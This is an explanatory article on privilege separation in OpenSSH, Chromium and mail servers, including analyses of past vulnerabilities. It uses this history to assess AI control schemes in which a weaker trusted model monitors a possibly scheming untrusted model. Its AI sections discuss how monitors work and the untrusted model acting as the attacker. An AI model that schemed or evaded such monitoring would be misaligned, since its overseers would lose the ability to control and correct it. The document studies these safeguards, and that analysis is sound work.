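# Privilege separation in software, and what its record implies for pairing trusted and untrusted AI models

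## What privilege separation is, and why it is compared with pairing AI models

Privilege separation divides a running program into parts with different powers. The part that handles data from untrusted sources can do very little by itself. When it needs to do more, such as open a protected file, it sends a request to a more privileged part, which grants or refuses it. An attacker who exploits a bug to take over the exposed part gains only that part's powers. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes the general method and applies it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Web browsers now use the same principle.

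AI researchers have since borrowed ideas from computer security. They want to use capable AI models whose intentions nobody can verify, and one proposal is to have a weaker model, which they trust more, check the stronger one. How much the history of split programs supports this proposal depends on how similar the two arrangements are.

### Privilege and least privilege

A privilege is the power to do something the system restricts, such as reading a password file or opening a network connection. Provos and colleagues worked with Unix, a family of operating systems whose kernel, or core, mainly distinguishes between the superuser, who can do almost anything, and everyone else. A service that needed one or two superuser powers therefore tended to run with all of them, so a single mistake anywhere in its code could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

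Such a service violates the principle of least privilege, which is older than privilege separation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, and compares this to the military rule of "need-to-know". The principle limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that can interact unintentionally, so there is less code to audit when someone suspects a misuse. The paper assumed that no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and that good principles could only make the flaws fewer and less serious. Privilege separation is based on the same assumption, so the designer accepts that bugs will remain and tries to confine most of them to parts of the program where they can do little harm.

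The same list of principles includes "separation of privilege", by which Saltzer and Schroeder meant requiring two keys to open a lock, as on a bank's safe-deposit box. Different people hold the keys, so no single deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Despite the similar name, this is a different idea from splitting a program. It resembles AI arrangements in which one model proposes an action and a second has to approve it.

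### A web browser, taken apart

Chromium is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Its design document *Multi-process Architecture* says that around 2006, one bug in the code that draws web pages could bring down a whole browser with every open tab. It also says that writing a page-drawing engine that never crashes is nearly impossible, as is writing one that is perfectly secure. Chromium's developers therefore moved the engine into separate processes, which are running programs whose memory the operating system keeps apart. The *browser process* runs the window and manages the other processes. *Renderer processes* interpret the pages, so they take in whatever any website sends. Firefox has a similar split, described in Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model*.

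Each isolated part of such a program is a compartment. Suppose that a malicious page exploits a bug in its renderer, so that the attacker's instructions now run there, and that the attacker wants a document from the user's disk. On Windows every process carries a token, a record that the system consults before it lets the process touch anything, and a renderer's token grants almost nothing. The attacker has to go through the browser process. Chromium's *Sandbox*, the design document for this machinery, gives the steps:

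1. Code in the renderer intercepts the call to Windows and forwards it to the browser process.
2. The browser process compares the call with a policy that it fixed before the renderer started and cannot change while the renderer runs. A rule might allow a renderer to open files in one log folder, for reading only, if their names match a certain pattern.
3. If the policy allows the call, the browser process makes it and sends back the result. Otherwise the call fails.

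The renderer also runs the policy check itself before it sends anything, but only to save time. Chromium's developers do not count that check as a security guarantee, since an attacker who controls the renderer also controls the check.

The browser process is the privileged monitor here, the part that holds the powers and decides which requests to carry out. Ideally it is small. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms simple enough for people to inspect line by line, because mistakes in them do not show up in normal use. Chromium fell short of this for years by running the code for network protocols inside the browser process, which led to some critical vulnerabilities, according to *The Chromium Chronicle #5* (Ade, 2019), a note for the browser's programmers.

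The interface between two compartments consists of the requests and data that may pass between them. Ade tells programmers to validate every message that reaches the browser process and to assume that all other processes are already compromised "and out to trick you". For instance, a renderer may misstate which website it is showing, so the browser process should check its own records instead. A privileged part that acts on such claims without checking them can use its powers on behalf of someone who lacks them, a fault that security researchers call the confused deputy.

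The enforcing layer keeps the compartments apart, and it can be the operating system, the hardware or the runtime of a programming language. Chromium's developers chose to rely on four mechanisms that Windows already has rather than add their own. These include the token and the job object, which stops a renderer from using the clipboard and from starting further processes. The sandbox is therefore about as secure as Windows. Chromium's developers acknowledge that the token cannot protect drives in the old FAT format, which carry no access permissions, and that a bug in Windows could let confined code past both the restrictions and the policy.

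The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the separation to hold. Anything outside it can misbehave, even maliciously, without defeating the system's security goals, according to the notes for CS 161, a computer security course at Berkeley. In the disk example above, the renderers are outside, while the browser process, Windows and the processor are inside. In *SoK*, Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) reviewed 211 research works and 61 production systems and found that some designs must also include the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, in the trusted computing base. An attacker who controls a renderer may be able to use a further flaw in the interface, the browser process or Windows to act outside the renderer's compartment, which is called a sandbox escape. Attackers build an exploit chain when they use several flaws in sequence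 because no single one gives them full control.

### Sandbox, safebox and mutual distrust

The renderer is a sandbox, a part of the program that its designers distrust and strip of privileges to protect the rest. Lefeuvre and colleagues distinguish this from two other trust arrangements. One is the safebox, which protects what is inside it by removing privileges from the rest of the program. Programmers typically use a safebox for cryptographic keys, so that an attacker who breaks in elsewhere cannot read them. The rest of the program cannot reach into the safebox, but *What is Compartmentalization?*, the FlexCap project's introductory page, points out that code inside it can reach the rest of the program.

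Under mutual distrust, neither side has privileges over the other. This roughly describes how Chromium's renderers relate to one another. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, the browser can limit each renderer to a single website's data and screen the messages that renderers send. A hostile page that takes over its own renderer therefore doesn't automatically gain access to email open in another tab. The distrust is only partial, because every renderer still depends on the browser process.

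A sandbox fails when something gets out and a safebox fails when something gets in, so a good record for sandboxes is weak evidence about safeboxes. Lefeuvre and colleagues conclude that compartmentalization, their broader word for dividing a program in any of these ways, has no single threat model, and they class the privilege separation of 2003 as the sandbox kind. Paired AI models seem to need some of both, because the overseers want to confine the stronger model and also need to protect the checking model from it.

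### Splitting a program and walling one off

These divisions are all inside one program, but engineers also isolate whole programs. A container gives a program its own view of files and the network but shares the host's kernel, while a virtual machine simulates an entire computer with its own operating system. Lefeuvre and colleagues exclude both from their definition, though they grant that the problems overlap.

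If an attacker captures an undivided web server running in a container, the container makes it hard to reach other programs on the machine, but the attacker still gets everything the server had, including its keys and its customers' records. Splitting the server into parts can protect those too. However, the parts have to exchange requests constantly, and an attacker can try to abuse every kind of request, whereas two virtual machines may have no need to communicate at all. Saltzer and Schroeder remarked that a user in a fully isolated system might as well have a private computer.

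In writing on AI, the meaning of "sandboxing" is usually closer to the whole-program sense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for limits on how an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, can affect the world, such as restrictions on posting to the internet and on editing a computer's files. Such limits confine the agent as a whole and do not specify who, if anyone, examines what it does within them.

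### Pairing AI models

Paired-model oversight, also called a trusted-untrusted protocol, is an arrangement in which a trusted AI model checks an untrusted one. The untrusted model is a capable one that its overseers treat as possibly working against them. The trusted model is one they judge unlikely to do that, usually because it is less capable. When it does the checking, it is called the checking model. People could do the checking instead, but Bengio and colleagues note that decisions often come too fast for people and that people tend to trust AI systems more than they should. In the same survey, they describe using one set of AI systems to oversee another as a current line of research. They say the wider field of "AI control", which deals with managing models that may be misaligned, is at an early stage. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists the monitoring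 of smarter untrusted systems by humans together with "relatively trusted weaker systems" among the research frontiers, and identifies as a core gap that the alignment of the overseeing AI is itself unverified.

AI safety researchers themselves draw the comparison with computer security. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes treating a model much like an untrusted insider at a company, with access controls, logs, audits and sandboxes. It adds layered monitoring, in which a system that takes little compute checks all outputs and passes the most suspicious or unclear ones to a more capable system that takes more. *AI Integrity* (2026) presents AI control as an extension of "zero trust", an approach to network security in which passing one check does not give anyone lasting access. Applied to models, this means that a model that does well in tests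 before release still needs checks afterwards. Chromium's developers similarly plan as if sandboxed code were malicious from almost the moment it starts, although nearly all of it is their own.

The word "trusted" means different things in software and in AI oversight. In software, a trusted part holds the powers, and the system depends on it whether or not anyone has good grounds for confidence in it. The CS 161 notes reserve "trustworthy" for a part that would justify that reliance. Their example is the Unix superuser account, which the system trusts by design, though one can only hope that the people with access to it are trustworthy. A model is called "trusted" when its overseers judge it unlikely to scheme, that is, to pursue aims of its own while hiding them. The untrusted model may therefore be the trusted part in the software sense, because it does the work and holds most of the powers,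 while the trusted model only reads and reports.

A second difference concerns the trusted computing base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) places an AI agent's model outside the base, as an untrusted component. The paper accepts that good behaviour by the model may reduce the burden on the defences, but holds that security must not depend on that behaviour alone. Paired-model oversight puts a model back inside the base. If the overseers rely on the checking model to catch harmful actions, then by the definition above it is part of what must work correctly.

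### Three tests of whether a design worked

People who say that privilege separation works can mean different things, and evidence for one claim may be worthless for another. The most direct claim is that it contained flaws. Provos and colleagues reported that their design completely contained bugs that had earlier compromised whole systems, including some that nobody knew of when they wrote it. One can check such a claim flaw by flaw, by finding out which compartment the faulty code ran in and what an attacker could have reached from there. This check can cover only flaws that somebody found and disclosed.

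A second test is whether attackers changed what they did. A boundary can limit the damage from many bugs and still achieve little if attackers find one more flaw and carry on. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this as "work factor", the effort needed to get round a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. Their example was a four-letter password, which allows 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second would get through them all in less than half a second. They warned that no such calculation is possible for most protection mechanisms, because the attacker gets in by finding a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long the search will take. What attackers did is therefore better evidence than any calculation made in advance. When the test is applied to a pair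 of AI models, the attacker to worry about is one of the two models.

The third test is how much work the design takes to build and maintain, and how much it slows the software. Provos and colleagues reported small changes to existing code and no noticeable loss of speed. Lefeuvre and colleagues also judge designs by performance, as well as by how much existing software programmers have to rewrite and whether people without special expertise can configure and maintain the result. They found that splitting programs is still far from common engineering practice, which is reason enough to examine the added work and lost speed as closely as the protection.

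## How a program is split: the design of OpenSSH

OpenSSH's server program, sshd, runs on the computer that people log in to and waits for network connections. Before Provos and colleagues redesigned it, sshd started a new process for each connection, which kept superuser powers until the user logged out. The process needed these powers only occasionally, for instance to open a terminal for the user or to sign data with the host key, the secret key that a computer uses to prove its identity. But the same process also decoded every incoming packet, including those from people who had not yet logged in, so a stranger could exploit a bug in the decoding.

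### One login, step by step

In the new design, the process that sshd starts for a connection becomes the privileged monitor. It forks, meaning that Unix makes a copy of it as a second process, called its child, and the child takes over all contact with the network. Before accepting any data, the child gives up its powers. It makes an empty directory the root of its file system, which puts every other file on the disk out of reach, and then switches to a user account that no other program uses. In OpenSSH's setup instructions the directory is /var/empty and the account is also called sshd. A login with a password then goes like this:

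1. The child and the user's machine agree on an encryption key. The calculation needs suitable numbers from a file that the child cannot open, so the child requests them and the monitor sends them back.
2. The server has to prove its identity. The child sends the monitor a hash, a short digest of everything the two machines have exchanged so far. The monitor signs it with the host key and returns the signature.
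3. The child passes on the user name. The monitor looks it up, remembers it, and reports whether that user may log in. If not, the exchange continues but every password fails.
4. The child passes on the password. The monitor checks it and answers yes or no.
5. After a yes, the child hands over the state of the session and exits. The monitor starts a new child, which takes on the user's account and continues from the same point.
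6. The new child requests a terminal, and the monitor creates one and passes it over.

The monitor accepts these requests only in order. Provos and colleagues built it as a finite-state machine, with a fixed set of stages and a list of permitted requests for each. At the start, the child may make only the requests in steps 1 and 2, each of them once. After the key exchange it may send only a user name, and after that it may try to authenticate. If the child sends a request that the current stage does not permit, the monitor terminates and the session ends. An attacker who has taken over the child can therefore try very few requests at any stage.

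Chromium's browser process, by contrast, applies the same policy to a renderer for as long as it runs. That would not work well for a login server, because whether a request is legitimate depends on what has already happened. Provos and colleagues make the same point about tools that confine a program from outside by filtering its calls to the operating system. Such a tool has no way to check whether a user has given the right password, so it has to permit everything that a logged-in user might need. The monitor checks the password itself, so a captured child gains nothing by falsely reporting that the check succeeded.

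### Information, capabilities and identity

Most requests are for information. The child sends a short message with a number for the type of request, and the monitor replies with a result, such as the yes or no in step 4. The choice of request affects what an attacker can steal. In step 2, the child asks for a signature, so an attacker who controls the child can get a signature while the host key stays in the monitor. If the monitor instead gave the child the key to do the signing, an attacker who controlled the child for a moment could copy it and use it from anywhere, long after the connection had closed. *Sun's Alternative "Privilege Separation" for OpenSSH* (2008), written by Sun Microsystems engineers who maintained their own version of the program, adds that a thief can use the key to pose as that computer when logging in to others that trust it. Sun's engineers still objected that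 the monitor would sign whatever the child gave it.

A capability request gives the child access that it can keep using. Unix checks permissions when a process opens a file. The process then holds a numbered handle, called a file descriptor, which serves as its permission to use the file and can be passed to another process. To provide a terminal, the monitor opens a device that belongs to the superuser, makes the user its owner, and sends the file descriptor to the child. The child can then read from and write to the terminal without further help from the monitor.

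Changing the child's identity was the hardest part to arrange. After login, the child should have the user's privileges, but a Unix process without superuser privileges cannot switch to another account, and the monitor had no portable way to switch it from outside. The old child therefore has to exit and a new one start.

### Moving a session between processes

Ending the child would normally lose the session, because the child's memory holds the encryption keys, the packet counters, data waiting to be sent and the compression state. Provos and colleagues call exporting all this "messy". If data has a fixed layout, the old child packs it and the new child unpacks it. The monitor passes the data along without unpacking it, so corrupted data cannot harm the monitor.

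Compression was more awkward. OpenSSH's compression library, zlib, treats the whole connection as one stream and builds up a dictionary from everything sent so far. The user's machine relies on the same dictionary, so the server cannot start afresh. zlib also manages the dictionary's memory itself, and that memory is full of references to particular addresses, so the dictionary has to keep those addresses when it moves. The solution was to make zlib use memory that the child shares with the monitor. This required a special memory manager and a second shared region for the manager's records.

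*Privman* (Kilpatrick, 2003), a library for splitting other programs, restarts the program under the user's account and has it resume as if the login had just succeeded. Kilpatrick reasoned that most of the state a program holds from before login can be discarded. He rejected OpenSSH's use of shared memory as too risky because it would add a large amount of trusted code.

OpenSSH's *release 7.4* (2016) supported Kilpatrick's point. It reported that some compilers could remove safety checks from the shared-memory manager, and that the child could reach the manager even with compression switched off. An attacker who had already taken over the child might have been able to use this flaw to attack the monitor. In response, OpenSSH's developers removed support for compression before login, which had been off by default for more than ten years.

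Provos and colleagues had considered a design that needed no such transfer. The first child would keep running to encrypt and decrypt traffic, and a second would run the user's commands. They rejected it because every login would take three processes instead of two and require extra copying of data between them. They also expected little gain in security, since someone who has logged in can usually run any command as that user.

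### How much code moved, and at what cost

Provos and colleagues counted the lines that run on each side of the split, including those in the outside libraries that the server uses:

| Source of the code | Lines without privilege | Lines with privilege |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH itself | 10,360 | 3,403 |
| OpenSSL (cryptography) | 3,138 | 4,109 |
| zlib (compression) | 4,091 | 0 |
| S/Key (one-time passwords) | 0 | 879 |
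| Total | 17,589 (67.7%) | 8,391 (32.3%) |

The monitor proper accounts for only 900 of the privileged lines. Nearly half of them belong to OpenSSL, which other people maintain.

To split OpenSSH, the programmers changed about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines, or 2%, and wrote about 3,000 new ones. Many of the changes wrap an existing function call, such as the one that checks a password, so that the monitor carries it out. Provos and colleagues say the work made the old code simpler, because they had to clean up the boundaries between its parts before separating them. Sun's engineers, however, called the model "quite complex" and counted about 20 types of request to the monitor in a version that ran on Sun's own operating system.

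Privilege separation slowed OpenSSH too little to matter. On a 1.13 GHz laptop, an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds with separation and 0.767 without, and sending a 10-megabyte file took 1.994 seconds with separation and 1.989 without. Both differences are smaller than the paper's stated margins of error. There was little reason to expect a slowdown, because large amounts of data never pass through the monitor. However, the test covered only single logins and transfers, not a server with thousands of users, each of whom needs one more process than before.

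### Would two thirds of new bugs be harmless?

Provos and colleagues estimated from the line count that two thirds of newly found or newly introduced bugs would not give an attacker extra powers. They called this a "back of the envelope" analysis and said it assumed that bugs are spread fairly evenly over the code.

It is easy to work out what happens if they are not. Let r be the number of bugs per line in the privileged code divided by the number per line in the rest. The share of bugs that fall on the harmless side is then

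0.677 / (0.677 + 0.323 × r).

With r = 1, this gives the paper's 68%. The share falls to 51% if privileged code has twice as many bugs per line, and to 41% if it has three times as many. It rises to 81% if privileged code has half as many.

There are reasons to expect r to be below 1. The privileged part is kept small so that people can inspect it closely, and inspection removes bugs. The child also does the work in which attackers had already found flaws, such as decoding packets. The paper examines five earlier security flaws in OpenSSH and the libraries it used, and finds that separation would have contained all of them. But five cases are weak evidence, because if each flaw had a 67.7% chance of being in the unprivileged code, all five would be there about one time in seven.

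Sun's engineers gave reasons to expect the opposite. They pointed out that the monitor still handles most user authentication. It reads the files in which users list their accepted keys, verifies signatures, and calls outside modules that check passwords. A bug in any of this is as dangerous as it was before the split. They also noted that the monitor decodes its messages with the same code that the child uses for network traffic, so that code doesn't fit neatly into either the privileged or the unprivileged line count. Inspecting OpenSSH closely also doesn't reveal bugs in the thousands of privileged lines in OpenSSL. Provos and colleagues themselves observe that no audit of OpenSSH could have found a flaw in zlib.

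The two-thirds figure looks reasonable as a rough guide for the code of 2003, and perhaps a little low. Even if it is right, a server with ten exploitable bugs would still have about three that lead to superuser powers, and an attacker needs only one. Provos and colleagues also conclude from the same count that only a third of the code now needs intensive auditing, which may be the more useful result.

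The estimate also counts a bug as harmless if it gives an attacker no extra privileges, even though the bug could still lead to damage. Provos and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker in control of the child could still open network connections from inside the machine, which other computers might trust because of their address. The programmer who wrote another well-known split program came to think that this kind of remaining damage undermines the whole approach.

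### qmail, Postfix and vsftpd

Daniel J. Bernstein began writing the mail server qmail in 1995 because he was frustrated with security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail server. qmail consists of separate programs that run under several user accounts and pass mail along through pipes and files. Much of it needs no monitor, because the operating system controls what each program can access. To deliver a message, for example, qmail starts a small program under the recipient's account, and Unix applies that person's file permissions.

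In March 1997 Bernstein offered $500 for the first security hole found in qmail, and ten years later nobody had collected. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) attributes this to qmail having very few bugs. He knew of four in the 1.0 releases, none of them a security hole. He says that splitting qmail to minimise privileges "didn't help at all". A hole in the program that sends mail out would have let an attacker read and alter all outgoing mail without becoming superuser, which would already be a disaster for a mail server.

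Bernstein does credit the separate processes with giving the programmer fewer chances to make a mistake, because each has little data of its own and cannot touch the others' variables. The split may have prevented bugs even if it never had to contain one. Instead of trimming privileges, he recommends confining code so tightly that it cannot do harm however badly it behaves. His example is a program that turns one compressed image into a bitmap and can do nothing else. An attacker who takes it over can choose what the picture looks like, but whoever made the image file could already do that. OpenSSH's first child comes closer to this standard than qmail's programs do, since it serves a single connection and ends with the login.

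Postfix, another replacement for Sendmail, also divides its work among separate programs, which a permanent master process starts as needed. Most can run with low privileges in a restricted directory. The programs that face the network have no direct path to those that deliver mail locally, so an intruder has to break through several in turn. Provos and colleagues thought this arrangement suited mail, where the parts do not have to interact closely, but was less suitable for a login server, where a session has to change from one set of privileges to another.

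The file-transfer server vsftpd is the closest of these to OpenSSH. An unprivileged child interprets everything that comes from the network, and a small privileged parent treats every request from the child as untrusted. For example, the child can ask the parent to make the superuser the owner of an uploaded file, but the parent will do this only for files that belong to the file-transfer account, and will not transfer ownership to anyone else. vsftpd also limits the parent, which works out after login which privileges it still needs and exits if it needs none. OpenSSH's monitor has to keep running because a user may want another terminal or a change of encryption keys at any time.

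Kilpatrick thought designs like those of qmail and vsftpd were practical only for new software. OpenSSH already existed as a single program, and much of the awkwardness in its design, above all the transfer of state, comes from splitting that program.

### From one program to several

The 2003 split divided OpenSSH's server into processes that all ran the same program. A forked child starts with a copy of its parent's code and memory, which weakens the guarantee that the child never holds the host key. In release 7.4, the developers fixed one such problem, a theoretical leak of key material into the child's memory, though nobody had seen it happen with normal-sized keys.

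By then separation had been the default for 14 years. The developers made it mandatory in the following version, according to OpenSSH's *Announce* message for 7.5. In 2024 they began to split the program itself. Miller (2024) wrote in *Splitting sshd* that the aim was to put all the privileged code in a separate program from the unprivileged code. A process that starts a different program gets fresh memory instead of a copy of its parent's.

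They have done this in stages. OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024) moved the handling of each session out of sshd and into a new program, sshd-session, leaving sshd with little to do except wait for connections. sshd is now much smaller because it no longer has to understand the SSH protocol. OpenSSH's *release 10.0* (2025) moved the code for authenticating users into a third program, sshd-auth. This is the code that strangers can reach, and it now shares no memory with the code for the rest of the connection. The server also unloads it once the user has logged in. The last stage described in Miller's *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?* (2024) would give the process that serves the user after login its own program too.

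The developers are still working on the problems that Provos and colleagues faced in 2003. OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026) introduced stricter checks on the session state that passes between the processes. A month later, *release 10.5* (2026) limited the server to one signature per host key when a user's machine asks it to prove that it holds those keys. It also made the server reject user keys of unacceptable types before interpreting them, so people who have not logged in can no longer reach some of the code for reading keys.

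## Which vulnerabilities separation contained and which it missed

Much of the published evidence on privilege separation comes from flaws in programs without it. The designers of three systems each collected old flaws and worked out how much harm they would have done under the new design. Flaws in separated programs already in use are better evidence because the boundary was actually in place. In July 2024, researchers disclosed two such flaws in OpenSSH a week apart. The mistakes were similar, but they were on opposite sides of the privilege boundary.

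### Old flaws under a new design

Each of the five flaws that Provos and colleagues examined had let an attacker become superuser. Attackers could exploit three of them without logging in: an integer overflow in code that handles network packets, a memory error in zlib, and an error in the code for challenge-response logins, where the user must answer a question from the server. The other two required a login first, one in the code that carries several streams of data over one connection and one in the code for Kerberos, a system for logging in to many machines at once. In the split server, the first three flaws would have given an attacker only the powers of the child process that handles the network, and the other two would have given no new powers.

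The paper does not explain how the five vulnerabilities were chosen. Those that came to light only after the split, apparently the Kerberos and challenge-response flaws, are stronger evidence, because nobody could have designed the separation around them. The analysis also assumes that the kernel is secure. This does not always hold. According to a footnote, a bug in an OpenBSD system call had let an attacker run code inside the kernel, where no separation between processes would help.

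The study of browsers is much larger. In 2008, Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, took all the security flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008. For each flaw they asked what an attacker could gain from it, and in which part of Chromium the faulty code would have run:

| Part of Chromium | All flaws | Flaws that let an attacker run any code |
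|---|---|---|
| Renderer (sandboxed) | 87 | 38 |
| Browser process (privileged) | 33 | 11 |
| Unclassified | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 129 | 54 |

Barth and colleagues conclude that the design would have mitigated 38 of the 54 most serious flaws, or 70%. This counts the five unclassified flaws as failures, which seems fair because four of the five concerned Internet Explorer's plug-ins, and Chromium at the time ran plug-ins outside the sandbox with all the user's privileges. Of the 11 flaws in the browser process, eight came from passing badly checked data to the operating system. Sandboxing more of the browser would not have helped with those eight, because some part of the browser still has to pass data to the operating system.

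These figures also allow a comparison of bugs per line between privileged code and the rest. Chromium's renderer had about 1,000,000 lines and its privileged browser process about 700,000. Dividing flaws by lines gives the privileged code 0.54 times as many flaws per line as the renderer, or 0.41 times as many counting only the most serious flaws. Both ratios are well below the 1 that Provos and colleagues assumed for OpenSSH, so for a browser the line count would have underestimated the benefit of separation. The calculation is rough because the lines are Chromium's, the flaws come from other browsers, and a single catalogue entry for Firefox could stand for 20 or 30 separate bugs.

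The ratio is low partly because the designers deliberately put code with a bad security record into the renderer, including the code for regular expressions, which search text for patterns. They then tested the design on flaws of the same kind, so a good result was likely.

"Mitigated" also had a narrow meaning. The design aimed to stop an attacker from installing lasting malware, recording what the user typed into other programs, and stealing files. An attacker who controlled a renderer could still take the cookies that keep people logged in, for every website, and read every password stored in the browser. Chromium's developers later reduced this problem by limiting each renderer to one website's data. The 70% figure also comes from a much smaller program than the one people use now, which Reis (2019), in *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre*, puts at more than five million lines.

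In *The Jury Is In* (2018), Biggs, Lee and Heiser asked a similar question about operating systems. Linux runs most of its services inside its kernel, which then had about 26 million lines of code, and a bug in any of these services can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel keeps only the most basic mechanisms in the kernel and runs device drivers, file systems and networking as separate programs with limited powers. The study used seL4, a microkernel of about 9,000 lines. The developers of seL4, who include Heiser, have proved mathematically that its code meets its specification.

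Biggs and colleagues started with all 115 Linux flaws rated critical as of late 2017 and left out three for lack of information. They imagined a bug-free application that needs the network, disk and screen, running on an seL4-based system with all of Linux's functions. Two authors independently judged how each flaw would affect this application, and the third settled disagreements.

| Effect on the application | Flaws | Share |
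|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 29% |
| None, if the microkernel is proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| A service may stop, but no data leaks or changes | 19 | 17% |
| Data may leak or change | 43 | 38% |
| As bad as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

The paper's main claim is that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. One of the five exceptions was in a phone's touchscreen driver. That driver needs access to an internal connection that an attacker could also use to rewrite the software that starts the phone. The attacker would then have control before the kernel started, so isolating the driver would not have helped.

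The 96% figure depends on a system that nobody had built and assumes that applications protect themselves against the services they use, for example by encrypting files before handing them to the file system. Biggs and colleagues concede that most existing applications do not. Some of the ratings could also easily have been different. The paper's text treats one file-system flaw as a threat only to availability, because the application could have encrypted its data, but the full list of ratings marks the same flaw as a threat to confidentiality and integrity too.

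The sample may also be smaller than it looks. Twelve of the 43 flaws in the fourth row have almost consecutive catalogue numbers and identical ratings, which suggests that some are variations on one mistake. If so, the paper's estimate of its statistical uncertainty, about nine percentage points, is too low. Systems based on microkernels also have critical flaws of their own. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, acknowledges them in three commercial products.

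### Why "would have contained" is weaker than "contained"

In all three studies, the researchers had helped build the design they were testing. That is a reason to check their judgements, and Biggs and colleagues made this possible by publishing every rating. But impartial judges would have faced much the same difficulty, because the method requires moving an old flaw into a new program and assuming that everything else stays the same.

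Splitting a program also adds code, which can have its own flaws, as OpenSSH's shared-memory manager did. It also changes where people look for flaws. When any bug in a browser gives an attacker control of the whole computer, people have little reason to search the privileged parts in particular. Once the renderer is sandboxed, a flaw in the browser process or the kernel becomes much more valuable. The flaws that attackers find in future are therefore likely to be on the privileged side more often than past ones were.

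Barth and colleagues also describe a flaw that falls between the two kinds of evidence. They found it in Chromium after building the sandbox but before the first public test version. A library that reads XML, a common data format, let a malicious page request and read material from elsewhere. When the developers tried this, the browser process blocked requests for files on the user's disk but fetched material from other websites, which the design was never meant to prevent. The boundary therefore worked as intended on a flaw that its designers had not known about. But the developers were testing their own product and had no reason to look for a second flaw as an attacker might.

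### A flaw in OpenSSH's unprivileged process

A better test came in 2023, when OpenSSH's developers fixed a double free (CVE-2023-25136), a bug in which a program frees the same memory twice and can corrupt its records of what is in use. An attacker could trigger it without logging in, on a server with default settings. An analysis by the security company Qualys, *double-free vulnerability in OpenSSH server 9.1* (2023), traces it to a change made in July 2022. The bug affected only version 9.1, released that October.

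The faulty code ran in the unprivileged process. By then OpenSSH also ran this process in a sandbox that restricts its system calls. A log in Qualys' *CVE-2023-25136* (2023) shows that when the researchers triggered the flaw, the process detected the memory error, but the sandbox blocked it from even printing an error message.

Eleven days after the first analysis, Qualys reported in *double-free vulnerability in OpenSSH server 9.1 (CVE-2023-25136)* (2023) that it could control which instruction the process would run next. Unangst (2023), in *double-free vulnerability in OpenSSH server 9.1 (CVE-2023-25136)*, quotes more of the message, in which Qualys wrote that this worked on an unpatched copy of OpenBSD 7.2 and was "only step 1". In a later update, Qualys limited the result to the 64-bit version of OpenBSD. It also described a leak of fragments of the unprivileged process's memory, which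 it thought unlikely to be useful.

In the undivided server of 2002, an attacker who got this far would have been running code as superuser. In version 9.1, the attacker would have been inside a process with almost no powers and would have needed at least one more flaw to get out. This is good evidence that the split reduced what an attacker could do with the flaw. It is weaker evidence of how well the sandbox would have held, because the published work was about taking over the process, not escaping from it. Separation also wasn't the only protection. Qualys had expected exploitation to be difficult partly because modern systems have protections against double frees, which are unrelated to privileges.

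### The two signal-handling flaws of 2024

By default, OpenSSH's server gives each client 120 seconds to log in. When the time runs out, the operating system interrupts the process with a signal, which starts a short piece of code called a signal handler. The interruption may come at any moment, even while the process is halfway through rearranging its memory, so the handler must avoid the many ordinary functions, including some that write to a log, that are unsafe to call then.

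Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) disclosed an unsafe handler in the privileged process. While reviewing that work, the security researcher known as Solar Designer noticed a related problem in the unprivileged child, and described it a week later. The two flaws compare as follows, according to Qualys and Solar Designer (2024), in *CVE-2024-6387*:

| | CVE-2024-6387 | CVE-2024-6409 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty process | Privileged, with no sandbox | Unprivileged child |
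| Origin | A safeguard from 2006, deleted by accident in 2020 | Red Hat's addition to OpenSSH's code |
| Systems affected | Linux systems that use the C library glibc | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, its derivatives and some versions of Fedora |
| Worst result | A stranger controls the machine as superuser | A stranger runs code with the child's few powers |
| Exploitation at disclosure | Shown on 32-bit test machines | Not attempted |

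This is close to a natural experiment. Both flaws were in the same program, involved the same kind of mistake, and were open to anyone who failed to log in on time. Their worst results differed mainly because the handler ran on different sides of the split. Unlike the retrospective studies, this comparison doesn't rely on imagining how an old flaw would behave in a redesigned program.

The comparison has limits. Solar Designer inferred the second flaw's lower impact from the child's reduced powers, without an exploit to confirm it, and pointed out that this flaw might be easier to exploit in some situations. An attacker might then prefer it. The first flaw was not easy to exploit. Qualys needed six to eight hours on average to gain control of a 32-bit virtual machine, and had not completed an attack on a 64-bit one when it published. GCVE's *CVE-2024-6387* (2024), a public vulnerability record,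 includes one outside source's report of successful exploitation, to which the source assigned a confidence of 70%. The record also shows that the flaw was not on the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

The two flaws also share a history. Mark Dowd, a security researcher, had reported the original problem in 2006, and OpenSSH's developers fixed it by making the handler exit immediately, without logging. In October 2020, a revision of the logging code accidentally removed that safeguard. The following year, the child's sandbox began reporting violations when the login time ran out. Damien Miller, one of the developers, wondered in the bug report why this had not happened before.

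Miller changed the child to call a clean-up function at that point instead of logging, but left the handler in the privileged process unchanged. Three years later, Solar Designer connected the sandbox violations to the flaw in that handler, and Qualys agreed that they had the same root cause. The violations were thus an early sign of the dangerous flaw, but they appeared in the child, where it mattered less, because the privileged process had no sandbox.

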